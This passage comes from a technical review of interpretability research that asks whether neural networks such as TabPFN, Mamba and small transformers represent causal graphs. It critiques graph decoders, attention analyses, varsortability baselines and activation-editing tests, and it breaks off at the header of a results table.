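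For a graph decoder, reversing every arrow in the labels would fail for a similar reason, because the decoder could swap the rows and columns of its output. Misreporting the interventions would be a better alteration. The record lists X₂ as the target when the program sets X₁, X₃ when it sets X₂, and so on, with X₁ listed when it sets X₅. The values in the records stay the same.

Researchers would feed these records to the original encoder and train a second decoder on its belief states, with the true graphs as labels. If the encoder only counts records, the second decoder can learn to undo the renaming and should score as well as the first. If the encoder has learned to infer causes from interventions, the wrong targets should lead to wrong inferences and make the graph harder to decode. Jin and Rinard's conditions should hold by symmetry if the variable order is random and the encoder treats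 the target's number as an ordinary input. If the encoder is as small as the one in the 2020 study, researchers could also train a second encoder under the altered rules and measure its contribution directly.

A positive difference would show that learning the real rules had made the graph easier to decode, but not that the encoder had finished the inference, because partly processed evidence could also produce a difference.

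### The controls compared

| Control | What changes | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero belief | Zeros replace the belief state | A score based only on what graphs have in common | Whether the encoder or the decoder inferred the graph |
| Shuffled belief states | Belief states come from other episodes | A score that does not depend on the particular episode | Whether the encoder or the decoder inferred the graph |
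| Raw data | The decoder receives the records | That the graph is just as easy to decode without the encoder | Whether a better raw-data decoder would close the gap |
| Random labels | Repeated graphs or sets of causes get fixed random labels | A decoder that relies on memorized labels | Causal discovery by the decoder; help from the representation on random labels |
| Larger decoders | The decoder gains units or layers | That only a complex decoder can recover the graph | Simple computations, such as subtracting counts |
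| Online code length | The score includes the cost of learning from labelled graphs | That equal accuracy took equal effort | Whether the belief state contains a graph or convenient statistics |
| Random encoder | The encoder keeps its random weights | That the architecture and decoder are enough | Whether training produced a graph or just better features |
| Reverse predictivity | The graph predicts the belief state | That the graph explains only a small share of the variance | Counts that vary with the graph; graphs represented nonlinearly |
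| Unseen graphs | The test graphs and their relabelled copies are new | Memorized whole graphs | Causal discovery by the decoder; familiar sets of causes |
| Altered rules | The records or labels follow different rules | That the score owes nothing to the rules the encoder learned | How much of the inference the encoder completed |

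## What did a graph decoder find in a pretrained model of tables?

Ke and colleagues built their own encoder for the 2020 test. In *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (November 2025), Swelam, Purucker and colleagues ran a similar test on TabPFN, an existing transformer built to predict missing entries in tables. They froze TabPFN and trained a decoder to recover causal graphs from its internal vectors. Two of the six researchers had helped develop TabPFN.

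### A network trained to fill in tables

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe the version under test, TabPFN v2, in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. They trained it on about 100 million synthetic tables, each generated from its own structural causal model (SCM). For each table, a program samples a causal graph, feeds random noise into the variables without causes, and passes values along the arrows through small neural networks, decision trees and other functions. It picks some variables as columns and one as the target, then hides the target's value in some of the rows. The transformer receives the whole table, but not the graph, and has to predict the hidden values.

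Only part of the causal graph that a decoder tries to recover is useful for this task. The best prediction of a target depends on its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects, a set known as the Markov blanket. A network that can identify this set can ignore every other column. Learning how the other columns affect each other, or which members of the set are causes and which are effects, helps much less. No row of a table comes from an intervention, so causal direction matters only where the form of the equations reveals it.

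TabPFN also has no single belief state. It keeps a vector of 192 numbers for every cell of the table, and each of its 12 layers updates a cell's vector using first the other cells in its row and then those in its column. A table with 600 records of 20 variables has 12,000 cells, so each layer outputs 2.3 million numbers. Like a memory that stores every record, these vectors very probably contain all the information about the graph that is in the data. The experiment can therefore only show how accessible the graph is.

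### A decoder larger than the layers it reads

The decoder turns the cell vectors into a graph in four steps:

1. It starts with 30 learned vectors for each variable, which Swelam and colleagues call causal tokens. They are the same for every dataset.
2. Over four layers, the tokens attend to TabPFN's cell vectors, both across variables and across records, and collect information from them.
3. The decoder condenses each variable's 30 tokens into their maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation, which gives 768 numbers per variable.
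4. From these it computes one vector for the variable as a cause and another for the variable as an effect. The dot product of X's cause vector and Y's effect vector, passed through a sigmoid, is the probability of the arrow X→Y.

The last step comes from AVICI, the network that Lorch and colleagues trained directly for causal discovery. The formula gives every arrow a separate probability, so it allows cycles, but a penalty during training discourages them.

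The whole system has 6 million parameters, and training adjusts 3.6 million of them. The other 2.4 million are in the first four layers of TabPFN, about a third of the 7.24 million that *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) lists for all twelve layers. The trainable part is 1.5 times the size of the TabPFN layers it reads from.

Swelam and colleagues trained the decoder on 3.2 million datasets paired with their true graphs, using 32 datasets in each of 100,000 updates. Each dataset had 4 to 20 variables and 200 records. In three-quarters of the datasets, half of the records came from interventions on single variables. In the rest, all the records came from passive observation.

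To mark the interventions, the researchers paired every value with a flag showing whether the program had set it. TabPFN v2 can take two numbers per cell, so the flag fits without changes to the network. But the pretraining that Hollmann and colleagues describe gave such a flag no meaning, so TabPFN would treat it as more data, and the decoder had to learn what an intervention implies.

### The scores

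The test used 500 datasets with 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 variables and 600 records each, half of them from interventions. Swelam and colleagues compared their decoder with AVICI and three conventional methods: GIES, IGSP and DCDI. DCDI was so slow that they ran it on only 50 datasets.

The decoder's ROC AUC (how reliably real arrows rank above absent ones) was close to AVICI's and stayed stable as the number of variables grew. The decoder also beat the conventional methods on both ROC AUC and average precision, but it had the advantage of training on data from the same generator as the test data. The conventional methods also output a single graph without probabilities, which lowers both scores unless researchers rerun the methods on resampled data, as Lorch and colleagues did in their comparison.

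Average precision, which depends on how many false arrows rank near the top, fell as variables were added. Some of the fall is automatic because the chance level also drops. But AVICI's average precision stayed steadier on most types of graph despite the same drop in chance level, so the decoder was also worse at picking out the right arrows in larger systems.

The decline was smaller in sparse graphs and in graphs where a few variables have most of the arrows, and larger where many arrows were spread over many variables. Swelam and colleagues suggest that the decline comes from TabPFN's training, which rewards gathering information about one target regardless of how the other columns interact. This explanation fits the training task, but the decoder's own limits could produce the same pattern.

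Being close to AVICI also means less than it did in 2025, because AVICI's performance is a poor estimate of the best achievable performance. In *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*, Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues (2026) trained a network called TabPFN-CFM to output graphs as well as predictions. They report a score of 0.889 for their network on adjacency matrices with 1,024 records, compared with 0.623 for AVICI. PC, a classical algorithm based on independence tests, also scored higher than AVICI, at 0.685.

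### How much of the score belongs to TabPFN?

Swelam and colleagues trained their decoder on three other inputs to find out whether TabPFN contributed anything:

- the output of TabPFN's layers with random weights
- the embeddings before the first layer, when each cell's vector depends only on that cell
- the output of a TabPFN that they had fine-tuned to be worse at classification

The original TabPFN gave the best average precision. The comparison with the embeddings before the first layer is the most useful, because those embeddings are little more than the raw data in another format. The decoder did better after TabPFN had processed them, so the processing made the graph easier for this decoder to find. The decoder also did better with the original TabPFN than with random weights, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the improvement.

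The deliberately worsened network's lower score is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning a network to fail could damage almost anything in its vectors, including plain correlations that a decoder needs for causal discovery. Swelam and colleagues take the lower score as a sign that predictive skill and causal information go together. A better control would be a network fine-tuned by a similar amount without losing its predictive skill.

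Swelam and colleagues also varied the decoder. In one version, they removed it and fed the causal tokens into TabPFN as if they were rows to predict, so that TabPFN's own attention collected the information. This version had the lowest scores of the three designs they compared. They conclude that the decoder matters about as much as the choice of encoder.

This ablation may mean that the decoder does much of the causal discovery, or that frozen layers trained to predict a target can't easily output a graph even if their vectors describe one. The first explanation is at least feasible, because networks of this size can learn causal discovery from raw records. AVICI has 4.2 million parameters in eight layers. When Lorch and colleagues cut it to four layers, its average precision on 30-variable nonlinear systems fell only from 0.972 to 0.937. With eight layers and 100,000 training updates, as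 many as the TabPFN decoder had, it reached 0.955. The comparison isn't exact, because AVICI keeps updating its vectors for the data while the decoder's tokens read from fixed ones. Still, with 3.6 million parameters and 3.2 million labelled datasets, the decoder had enough capacity and examples to learn much of the task.

The results indicate that pretraining on prediction left TabPFN with vectors from which a large decoder can recover causal graphs more easily than from the raw table. The vectors may represent the arrows themselves, or they may hold good summaries of how each pair of columns varies together, from which the decoder works out the arrows. The size of the improvement would help distinguish these cases, but Swelam and colleagues published their scores as charts and did not discuss the gaps in numbers. They also report no linear probe and no curve of accuracy against the number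 of labelled graphs. The evidence that TabPFN represents arrows would be much stronger if a weighted sum of the vectors, or a decoder trained on a thousand graphs, came close to the full decoder's score.

### The middle layers

The decoder worked best on the output of TabPFN's layers 4 to 6, and Swelam and colleagues used layer 4 for their main results. They also tried a decoder in which each layer read from the corresponding layer of TabPFN. It scored lower than the standard design, so they infer that the causal information is complete after layer 4 and doesn't build up in stages that a decoder needs to follow.

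Decoder size may confound the comparison of layers. Swelam and colleagues give the decoder as many layers as the part of TabPFN it reads, and they label the comparison as one of "different encoder/decoder layers". If they followed that rule throughout, the test of layer 1 used a one-layer decoder, which could explain its low score. The drop in the last layers would need another explanation, because the decoders there would have been the largest.

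### Arrows in the attention weights

In a second study, *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026) wanted to use causal graphs to improve TabPFN's predictions for patients with spinal cord injuries. They first examined what TabPFN v2 already does with artificial data from 300 linear and 300 nonlinear SCMs, each with 5 to 12 variables. Rather than apply a large decoder to the vectors, they recorded attention weights, which determine how much each cell draws on every other cell in its row.

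Li and colleagues' main measure needs no training. It averages the attention weights over the six heads in a layer and compares the target's attention to its direct causes with its attention to other variables. For arrows between variables other than the target, this average was close to chance, so they fitted a logistic regression to the six weights for each pair. The table gives the ROC AUC of both measures on linear systems, for the classification and regression versions of TabPFN. Layer numbers in the table start at 1 to match the decoder study, while Li and colleagues start at 0.

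| Layer | Target's causes, classification | Target's causes, regression | Other arrows (fitted), classification | Other arrows (fitted), regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.19 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.91 | – | – |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.90 | – | – |
| 7 | – | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.93 | 0.96 | – | – |
| 11 | 0.94 | 0.98 | – | – |
| 12 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

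Li and colleagues call the jump at the fifth layer a "causal phase transition". By the last layer, a direct cause receives an average weight of 0.276, compared with 0.076 for both indirect causes and unrelated variables. Causes that raise the target and causes that lower it get nearly the same weight.

The regression version gives reason to doubt that the transition is sudden. At the second layer, the target already attends less to its causes than to other variables, which produces a ROC AUC of 0.19. That is as informative as 0.81, because reversing the ranking turns one into the other.

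A bigger problem is that the target was always the last variable in the causal order, so it had no effects and its direct causes made up its entire Markov blanket. Any good predictor should concentrate on those variables, whether or not it represents them as causes. In the exercise example, this is like always predicting health and never predicting exercise. To test direction, the target would need to have both causes and effects, because a network that attends only to useful columns would then attend to the effects as well.

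The arrows between the other variables are closer to what a graph decoder has to find, but the evidence for them is much weaker. The scores for classification are highest in the first layer and then decline slightly, while those for regression stay about level. In the first layer, cells attend to their own row before rows exchange any information, so the network can't yet have compared rows. A score of 0.68 there probably reflects correlations between columns, which appear once the weights from many rows are combined.

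### Adding a graph from outside

Li and colleagues then edited TabPFN's activations without changing its weights, a method they call steering. They added a constant to the target's attention scores for chosen variables, such as all the target's direct and indirect causes. For classification, they did this in the last three layers.

On 144 synthetic systems, they trained on passive records and tested on records in which an intervention had broken some misleading correlations. Steering towards the true causes raised ROC AUC by an average of 0.011 when they chose the steering strength using a different kind of shift from the one in the test, and by 0.029 when the two shifts matched. Steering with random graphs of the same density did less well, so the benefit depended on which variables the edit favoured. Editing attention between the other variables at a fixed strength had little effect or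 made predictions worse.

The results with patients were mostly null. Steering towards the Markov blanket at a fixed strength improved one of five predictions, the length of stay after surgery. When Li and colleagues chose the strength using only the training data, that gain was within the noise.

The synthetic gains show that TabPFN's output depends on where the target attends, but not that TabPFN already encoded the graph, because the researchers supplied it. If the network had already relied only on the true causes, the edit would have had little to improve.

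### Do the two studies agree?

The decoding and attention results point to roughly the same layers. The decoder does best on the output of layers 4 to 6, and attention from the target starts to favour its causes at layers 5 and 6. Attention to those causes then keeps sharpening until layer 11, while the decoder's score falls in the late layers. There is no jump in attention for the arrows between other variables, which make up most of a decoded graph.

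These results can all be true, because the studies measured different things. The decoder read the vectors of ordinary columns, and by Swelam and colleagues' description, no variable served as the target. Li and colleagues measured how information moves between cells, and their strong result concerns only the target. TabPFN may summarize the relations between columns in its middle layers and then pass the relevant information to the target.

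Other work on TabPFN fits that order. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found that the network computes the content of its answer early and uses later layers to convert it into the form its output needs. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a probe's average accuracy at reading the class from TabPFN v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.78 between layers 8 and 9. But neither result concerns causal graphs, and a network that only selected useful columns could go through the same stages.

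The layer numbers may not carry over to newer versions either. TabPFN-2.5 has 24 layers, and when Li and colleagues steered it at the same fixed strength, the gain on synthetic systems was 0.003, compared with 0.021 for v2, although the two models predicted about equally well. TabPFN-3 merges each row into a single vector before it compares rows. The decoder by Swelam and colleagues needs separate vectors for each variable, so it would have to be redesigned to work on those later layers.

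## Would a simpler method find the same graph in the data?

Both studies of TabPFN used synthetic systems, because researchers rarely know the true causal graph of a real one. But simple statistics of synthetic data can reveal the graph. If sorting the variables by their variance already recovers most of the arrows, a decoder could recover the same arrows from a network that holds little more than variances.

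### Variance that grows along the causal order

In the exercise example, A := U₁ and E := −A + U₂, and both noise terms have variance 1. Exercise inherits the variance of age and adds its own noise:

Var(E) = (−1)² × Var(A) + Var(U₂) = 1 + 1 = 2

In simulations, an effect usually varies more than its cause, as Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021). If an effect has only one cause, which acts on it with strength w, its variance is smaller than the cause's only when its noise variance is below (1 − w²) times the cause's variance. With typical benchmark settings and a cause that has no causes itself, the effect has the larger variance in more than 93% of pairs.

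Reisach and colleagues call the resulting pattern varsortability and measure it as the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 means that the variances are uninformative about that order. Average varsortability was above 0.94 in their linear simulations and above 0.71 in common nonlinear ones.

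One baseline sorts the variables by variance and then uses Lasso regression to predict each one from those before it. Lasso sets weak coefficients to zero. This baseline matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two methods that search for a graph by gradient descent.

NOTEARS minimizes squared error, which is sensitive to the same pattern. For age and exercise, the total error is 1 + 1 = 2 under A→E and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 under E→A, so the correct arrow has the lower error. Measuring exercise in units twice as large cuts its variance to 0.5. The totals then become 1.25 for A→E and 1 for E→A, which favors the wrong arrow.

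Health has a variance of 11 in the same example, so sorting by variance gives the correct order of age, exercise, health. But the rival model, in which health affects exercise, produces exactly the same variances, so sorting gives E→H whichever model is true. Sorting scores well only if variance usually increases along the causal order in the systems the generator produces, and a decoder trained on thousands of those systems can learn the same rule. Shuffling the variable labels fixes the leak from a fixed order but doesn't stop the decoder from using the variances.

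A similar leak probably affects the 2020 study by Ke and colleagues, even though its variables are binary. Suppose X₁ causes X₂ and X₂ causes X₃, with each effect copying its cause. The program sets each variable in a fifth of the records, and half of those settings change it from its usual value. X₁ then differs from its usual value in about 10% of records, X₂ in about 20% because it also follows X₁, and X₃ in about 30%. With values of −1 and +1, the variances are 0.36, 0.64 and 0.84. The leak is only partial, since an AND gate whose causes are normally −1 doesn't respond when just one of them changes. Still, counting how often each variable differs from its usual value would reveal part of the causal order, and Ke and colleagues report no baseline that uses such counts.

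### What standardizing repairs

Standardizing rescales every variable to a variance of 1, so varsortability falls to exactly 0.5. In experiments by Reisach and colleagues, the sorting baseline then did no better than regression in a random order, and NOTEARS did far worse than on the raw data. The cause of that drop is disputed. Lohse and Wahl (2024), in *Sortability of Time Series Data*, cite the alternative explanation that NOTEARS assumes equal noise variances, which standardizing violates.

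Correlations still carry information about causal direction after the variables are standardized. In a chain X₁→X₂→X₃ where every effect has strength 1 and every noise term has variance 1, the raw variances are 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is 0.71 between X₁ and X₂ and 0.82 between X₂ and X₃. It rises because each variable inherits more variance than the one before it, while the noise variance stays the same. The reversed chain is Markov equivalent, but when a generator draws effect strengths and noise variances independently, guessing that correlations rise in the causal direction is right more often than chance.

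*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (Reisach, Tami and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general version of this leak. A variable's R², the share of its variance that the other variables can explain, also tends to rise along the causal order, and rescaling the variables doesn't change R². In the exercise example, R² is 0.75 for exercise, 0.83 for age and 0.91 for health. Sorting by R² gets two of the three arrows right, including E→H. On standardized 20-variable systems where R² followed the causal order closely, sorting by R² and then regressing matched or beat established methods.

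A better fix is to standardize each variable as the program generates it, before using its value to compute the variables it causes. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) reports that the sorting baselines can't exploit data generated this way, while some causal discovery algorithms still recover structure from it.

Some real systems may have such patterns too. In two real datasets with known causes, Lohse and Wahl found that variance tended to fall along the causal order in measurements of river flow and to rise in data from a laboratory device called the Causal Chamber. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) therefore suggests treating sortability as an explicit assumption that a method may exploit. That is reasonable when the goal is to find the graph, but even a genuine pattern is a problem when testing what a network has learned, because a decoder can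 exploit it without relying on the encoder.

### Graphs read from predictors without labels

There is a good argument that prediction alone can teach a network causal structure. Several studies extract a graph from a trained predictor without training a decoder, so graph labels can't contribute to the result. However, the result depends heavily on the studies' assumptions.

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, extract graphs from the attention weights of transformers that predict moves in Othello and chess. They treat the last layer's attention matrix as a record of how strongly each move influences later ones, convert it into a covariance matrix, and run conditional independence tests on that matrix. This produces a separate graph for each game and attention head. They assume that the system is linear with normally distributed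 noise, and that the independences in the data match those implied by the graph (the Markov and faithfulness assumptions). The method allows for hidden causes, and the order of the moves limits which way arrows can point.

Rohekar and colleagues had no true graph to score these graphs against, so they measured how clearly the tests separated dependent from independent moves. The models made legal moves more often when the separation was clearer. Removing the attention heads with the least clear structure also did less harm than removing those with the clearest. These results link the structure in attention to legal play, but a model that handles a position well could have more orderly attention for other reasons.

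In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) trained transformers to forecast several variables over time, then measured how sensitive each forecast was to each past value. They prove that variable j at lag ℓ is a direct cause of variable i exactly when

E[ ( ∂ log p(Xᵢ,ₜ | past) / ∂xⱼ,ₜ₋ℓ )² ] > 0

In words, changing the past value must change the predicted distribution, with all other past values held fixed. The theorem needs four main assumptions:

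- No hidden cause creates a dependence between a variable and something that doesn't cause it.
- No effect is instantaneous.
- The network's input reaches back far enough to include every direct cause.
- No effects cancel out exactly.

Time order then determines the direction of every arrow. In simulations, the method did as well as or better than conventional ones overall. Its advantage was clearest in systems that were nonlinear, had long delays or had many variables. In linear systems, simple methods did well with less data. Hidden causes and instantaneous effects produced false arrows, which is consistent with the theorem.

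In *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, Math and Lienhart apply a similar idea to sequences of discrete events, such as fault codes from a car. They compare a network's prediction of a later event with and without an earlier one, filling the gap between the two with random events. Their method assumes a known time order, no hidden causes, a network close to the true distribution, and effects larger than the network's error. An earlier version of the method, in *TRACE* (2026), reached an F1 score of 0.91 on simulated sequences with 1,000 event types, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative, 0.50 for attention weights, and 0.09 for a rule that treats the most frequent events as the causes of everything. The rule's low score shows that event frequency alone doesn't recover the graph in these sequences. But all the stronger alternatives also extracted the graph from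 a trained network, so the comparison doesn't show whether a method applied directly to the training sequences would have done as well.

Wang and colleagues note that their theorem holds for any model that fits the conditional distribution, not just transformers. Under the four assumptions, the graph is a property of the prediction problem, so finding it in a network is a sign that the network predicts accurately. If the system is linear, a good linear regression will reveal the same graph. Researchers have to run that regression and compare the results to show that the network has learned something the regression would miss.

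### Five tests of a graph read from the weights

Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) ran such comparisons in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure*, and their own initial finding did not survive. They had trained Mamba, a type of recurrent network, to predict the next step of a time series. One weight matrix, W_in, compresses the variables' current values into an internal vector, and another, W_out, turns the network's internal vector into predictions. They took the size of each entry in the product as the strength of an arrow:

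S = |W_out W_in|

The entry in row i and column j represents the arrow from j to i. The graph comes directly from the weights of a network trained on a single system, without a belief state or a trained decoder. In early experiments it closely matched the true Granger-causal graph, in which an arrow means that one variable's past improves the prediction of another. Data from interventions seemed to help this method more than it helped Lasso.

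**A linear model.** Lade and colleagues replaced Mamba with a purely linear network of matched capacity that also compresses its input. Across six synthetic datasets and ten random starts, it matched or beat Mamba on every dataset. The table gives the ROC AUC for the four datasets they report in detail:

| System | Variables | Mamba | Linear network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear chain | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
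| Random linear system | 10 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| System that switches between regimes | 3 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 0.52 | 0.94 |

The linear network does little more than regress each value on the values one step earlier, so the graph did not depend on anything specific to Mamba. Mamba's low score on the Lorenz system may be partly due to the extraction method, which uses only the first and last matrices and ignores everything between them.

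**Tuned regression.** The next test compared the network with four kinds of linear regression, in 48 settings with 10 or 20 variables and short series. The network recovered the graph better than the best regression in 6 settings and predicted better in none. Lasso was the best regression for graph recovery in 38 of the 48 settings. On another set of synthetic systems with 20 variables, Lasso's ROC AUC was 0.98 and the network's was 0.73. Because the network was also the worse forecaster, these results don't rule out that a better forecaster would reveal a better graph.

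**Benchmarks beyond the first simulations.** Lorenz-96 is a simplified model of the atmosphere whose equations determine the true graph. The best score came from PCMCI, which tests conditional independence across time lags:

| Method on Lorenz-96 | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| PCMCI | 0.986 |
| DYNOTEARS (NOTEARS for time series) | 0.983 |
| Granger test on pairs of variables | 0.979 |
| Tuned Lasso | 0.974 |
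| Network with several past steps as input | 0.916 |
| Mamba | 0.722 |

The second dataset has six monthly climate indices from 1962 to 2024, with a "true" graph taken from the research literature. At first the graph included arrows between ENSO and SOI, two indices that measure the same physical signal with opposite signs. These arrows are true by definition, and any method that detects correlation finds them. Removing them moved the Granger test from first to last among the six methods in the original comparison, from 0.819 to 0.605, and moved Mamba from fourth to first, from 0.792 to 0.864.

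Lade and colleagues don't count this as a win for Mamba. Only three arrows remained (the text mentions removing two, but the table goes from six to three). The ROC AUC compares each of the three real arrows with each of the 27 absent ones, which makes 81 pairs, and the gap between Lasso and the last-placed Granger test is only two pairs. VAR-LiNGAM, a method they added later, scored 0.901. On the third dataset, share prices, Mamba scored 0.447, slightly worse than chance.

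In early results from Lade and colleagues, adding interventional records helped the network more than Lasso in all 12 combinations of system size and series length (p < 10⁻⁵), but it also made the dataset larger. They then added a control with the same total number of records, all of them passive. Compared with that control, interventions improved the network's ROC AUC by only 0.03 to 0.05. They attribute roughly 60% of the original advantage to sample size. They had earlier raised the number of random starts from 5 to 20, which made the result look more certain but couldn't reveal the effect of sample size.

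The network's advantage also depended on the type of intervention. The original experiments had set a variable to a new random value at every step. When Lade and colleagues held it constant instead, the network's average advantage over Lasso fell to 0.002 and was significant in only 3 of the 12 combinations. Random settings particularly hurt Lasso because it fits a separate equation to each variable, and a value set from outside carries no information about that variable's usual causes. The comparison would have been fairer if each variable's equation had been fitted without the rows where that variable was set, just as Cooper and Yoo's formula leaves them out of that variable's counts.

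The last comparison used the Granger test, a classical method, under the same size-matched protocol. Interventions with random settings improved its ROC AUC by 0.040 with 20 variables and 0.095 with 30, compared with at most 0.054 for the network. The network's remaining gain is therefore not specific evidence about what it learned.

The network kept a few narrow advantages over simpler methods. In one mildly nonlinear setting, with 20 variables and 300 time steps, it beat the best regression in 87% of comparisons, by 0.121 on average. With stronger nonlinearity, both methods failed. In larger systems, the network also improved more than Lasso when given additional passive records.

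The study refutes one way of reading a graph from a network's weights, and the claim that this method succeeded because of the network. It does not test a decoder trained on belief states or the sensitivity method of Wang and colleagues, which takes the whole network into account. Its mildly nonlinear result is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that networks do best where simple methods make the wrong assumptions.

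### Checks for a graph-decoder study

Most of these comparisons cost little next to training an encoder, and a graph-decoder study could adopt them as follows:

- Report how well variance and R² follow the causal order in the test systems, and score the two sorting baselines and a random-order regression on the same data. *Composable Causality* (2026), a benchmark for time series, shows why. On its raw data, sorting by variance and regressing reached an F1 score of 0.93, compared with 0.99 for DYNOTEARS.
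- Train the same decoder on nothing but the variances, R² values and correlations of the variables. This is a narrow form of the raw-data control, and a tie would mean that the decoding score is no evidence of anything beyond these summaries.
- Train a linear encoder of the same size on the same prediction task, and decode from that too.
- Run a tuned sparse regression and at least one classical causal method on the same records, including the interventions.
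- Match the number of records before crediting interventions. The 2020 study offers no such comparison, because all its records came from interventions. Researchers should also decide in advance what counts as an intervention.
- Check the true graph for arrows that hold by definition. Simulated graphs rarely have this problem, but the tool-call graph that Sun and Kazakov decoded consists entirely of arrows defined by shared text.
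- Test on systems from a different generator. *CausalArena* found that the ranking of methods changes substantially between families of systems, and warns that a pretrained model's score may reflect overlap between its training and test data.

When a simple method ties with the decoder, the belief state may still hold the graph, since both can succeed on easy data. Researchers can check whether the decoder relies on a cue such as variance by testing it on systems where that cue suggests the wrong causal direction. In the rival exercise model, health causes exercise but has the larger variance, so a decoder that relies on variance will reverse the arrow. That arrow is identifiable only if the test records include interventions on exercise or health.

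## Does the network use the graph that the decoder finds?

A decoder that infers the causal order from variances can find a fairly accurate graph in a network that uses only the variances. Barez and colleagues describe the same problem in language models, where a probe for parts of speech may instead detect how common each word is.

Even when a network uses a graph, the decoder may read it from a part of the vector that the network doesn't use. If the vector holds two copies of an arrow and later layers read only the first, a decoder that reads the second is just as accurate. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that probes along many different directions can be equally accurate, and that accuracy can't show which of these directions, if any, the network uses.

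One way to test whether a network uses information is to delete it. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes what a probe can read and measures how the network's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts their finding that a property's probing accuracy need not correlate with its importance for the task. For a causal graph, deletion can show that predictions get worse, but not that they depended on the graph's arrows in the right way.

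### Replacing one graph with another

An activation edit that swaps one graph for another gives a sharper test, because the new graph determines what the output should become:

1. Choose a causal system and a query, such as the effect of setting exercise to 3. Calculate the right answer for the real system and for one with an arrow added, removed or reversed.
2. Change the network's activations until the decoder outputs the altered graph. With a linear decoder, this means adding a multiple of one direction. With other decoders, researchers can use gradient descent on the activations and leave all the weights alone.
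3. Run the rest of the network from the edited activations.
4. Compare the new output with both calculated answers.

The prediction has to reach the new answer, not just move towards it, because damaging the network could also move the prediction closer. Predictions that don't depend on the arrow should stay where they were. Edits along random directions show how often such changes happen by chance.

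*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports these comparisons for a taxi's position instead of a causal graph. The researchers chose two intersections that were each one move from the same goal but required different moves. They subtracted the direction for the taxi's real intersection from the activations and added the direction for the other one. Across 200 scenes, the network then chose the right move for the new position 93.0% of the time. It never chose that move without an edit, and chose it 8.0% of the time when the edit used directions for random intersections.

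### A network that learned 59,049 causal systems

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, applied such an edit to a causal graph. They trained a 12-layer transformer on text in a made-up language about linear SCMs with four variables. Each variable follows the equation

Vⱼ := wⱼⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼ Vᵢ + Uⱼ, where the sum runs over every i smaller than j

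The constant wⱼⱼ shifts Vⱼ, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from Vᵢ to Vⱼ, and Uⱼ is noise. Each of the ten weights is −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible systems. An arrow weight of 0 means there is no arrow. Causes always have lower numbers than their effects, so the decoder never has to infer an arrow's direction.

The text contained two types of string, each starting with a label for its type and a four-letter code for the system. A DATA string lists up to two interventions and one noisy sample of the variables under those interventions. An INFERENCE string describes a counterfactual, which is what would have happened in a particular case if someone had intervened. It gives one or two observed values and up to two interventions, then the exact mean and standard deviation that each variable would have had.

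Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained the network only to predict the next token. For most systems, it received about 3,000 strings of each type over 300 rounds of training. For 1,000 randomly chosen systems, they left out all the INFERENCE strings, so the network received noisy data about these systems but no counterfactual answers.

They then asked 10,000 counterfactual queries and measured the average error:

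| Systems | Error in mean, network | Error in mean, baseline | Error in standard deviation, network | Error in standard deviation, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types of string in training | 0.017 | 2.340 | 0.000 | 0.153 |
| DATA strings only | 0.016 | 2.237 | 0.001 | 0.156 |

The baseline always gives the average answer. Numbers in the text have one decimal place, so the network's typical error is well below 0.1, the smallest difference the text can express. The network can't have memorized the answers for the 1,000 systems. In the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that the network must have combined causal structures it had discovered with a general method of counterfactual inference.

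### Knowledge stored under a code

How to interpret the decoding result depends on whether the four-letter codes reveal the weights. Butkus and Kriegeskorte give system number 12,002 the code ARTQ, which is 12,002 in base 26 if A counts as 0 and Z as 25 (17 × 26² + 19 × 26 + 16). They call the index arbitrary, but if they had numbered the systems by counting through all combinations of weights, the first letter alone would reveal one of the ten weights 89% of the time. However, their linear decoders were close to chance on every weight in the first two layers, which suggests that the codes revealed nothing about the weights.

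The decoders read the activations at the last letter of the code, before any values appear in the string. At that point the prompt contains no data from which the network could work out the system, so it must be retrieving knowledge that it stored in its weights during training. This rules out a belief state built up from observations in the current episode. The experiment also can't show whether the network could discover the structure of a new system, because it would have learned nothing about that system's code.

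One advantage of the codes is that the decoder can't carry out causal discovery on records, because the input contains none. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a transformer's final vector almost always preserves its input, but here the input is only a name, so recovering it wouldn't help the decoder. Any information the decoder gets about the system must therefore come from the network's training. The vector could still hold convenient statistics about the system rather than its graph.

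Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a linear decoder for each weight and layer on 57,049 systems and tested it on 1,000 others. They used only systems for which the network was trained on both types of string, so the decoding results don't cover the systems whose counterfactuals they withheld. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, for half of the layers. Guessing would score 33%.

| Layer | w₁₁ | w₂₂ | w₃₃ | w₄₄ | w₁₂ | w₂₃ | w₃₄ | w₁₃ | w₂₄ | w₁₄ |
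|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
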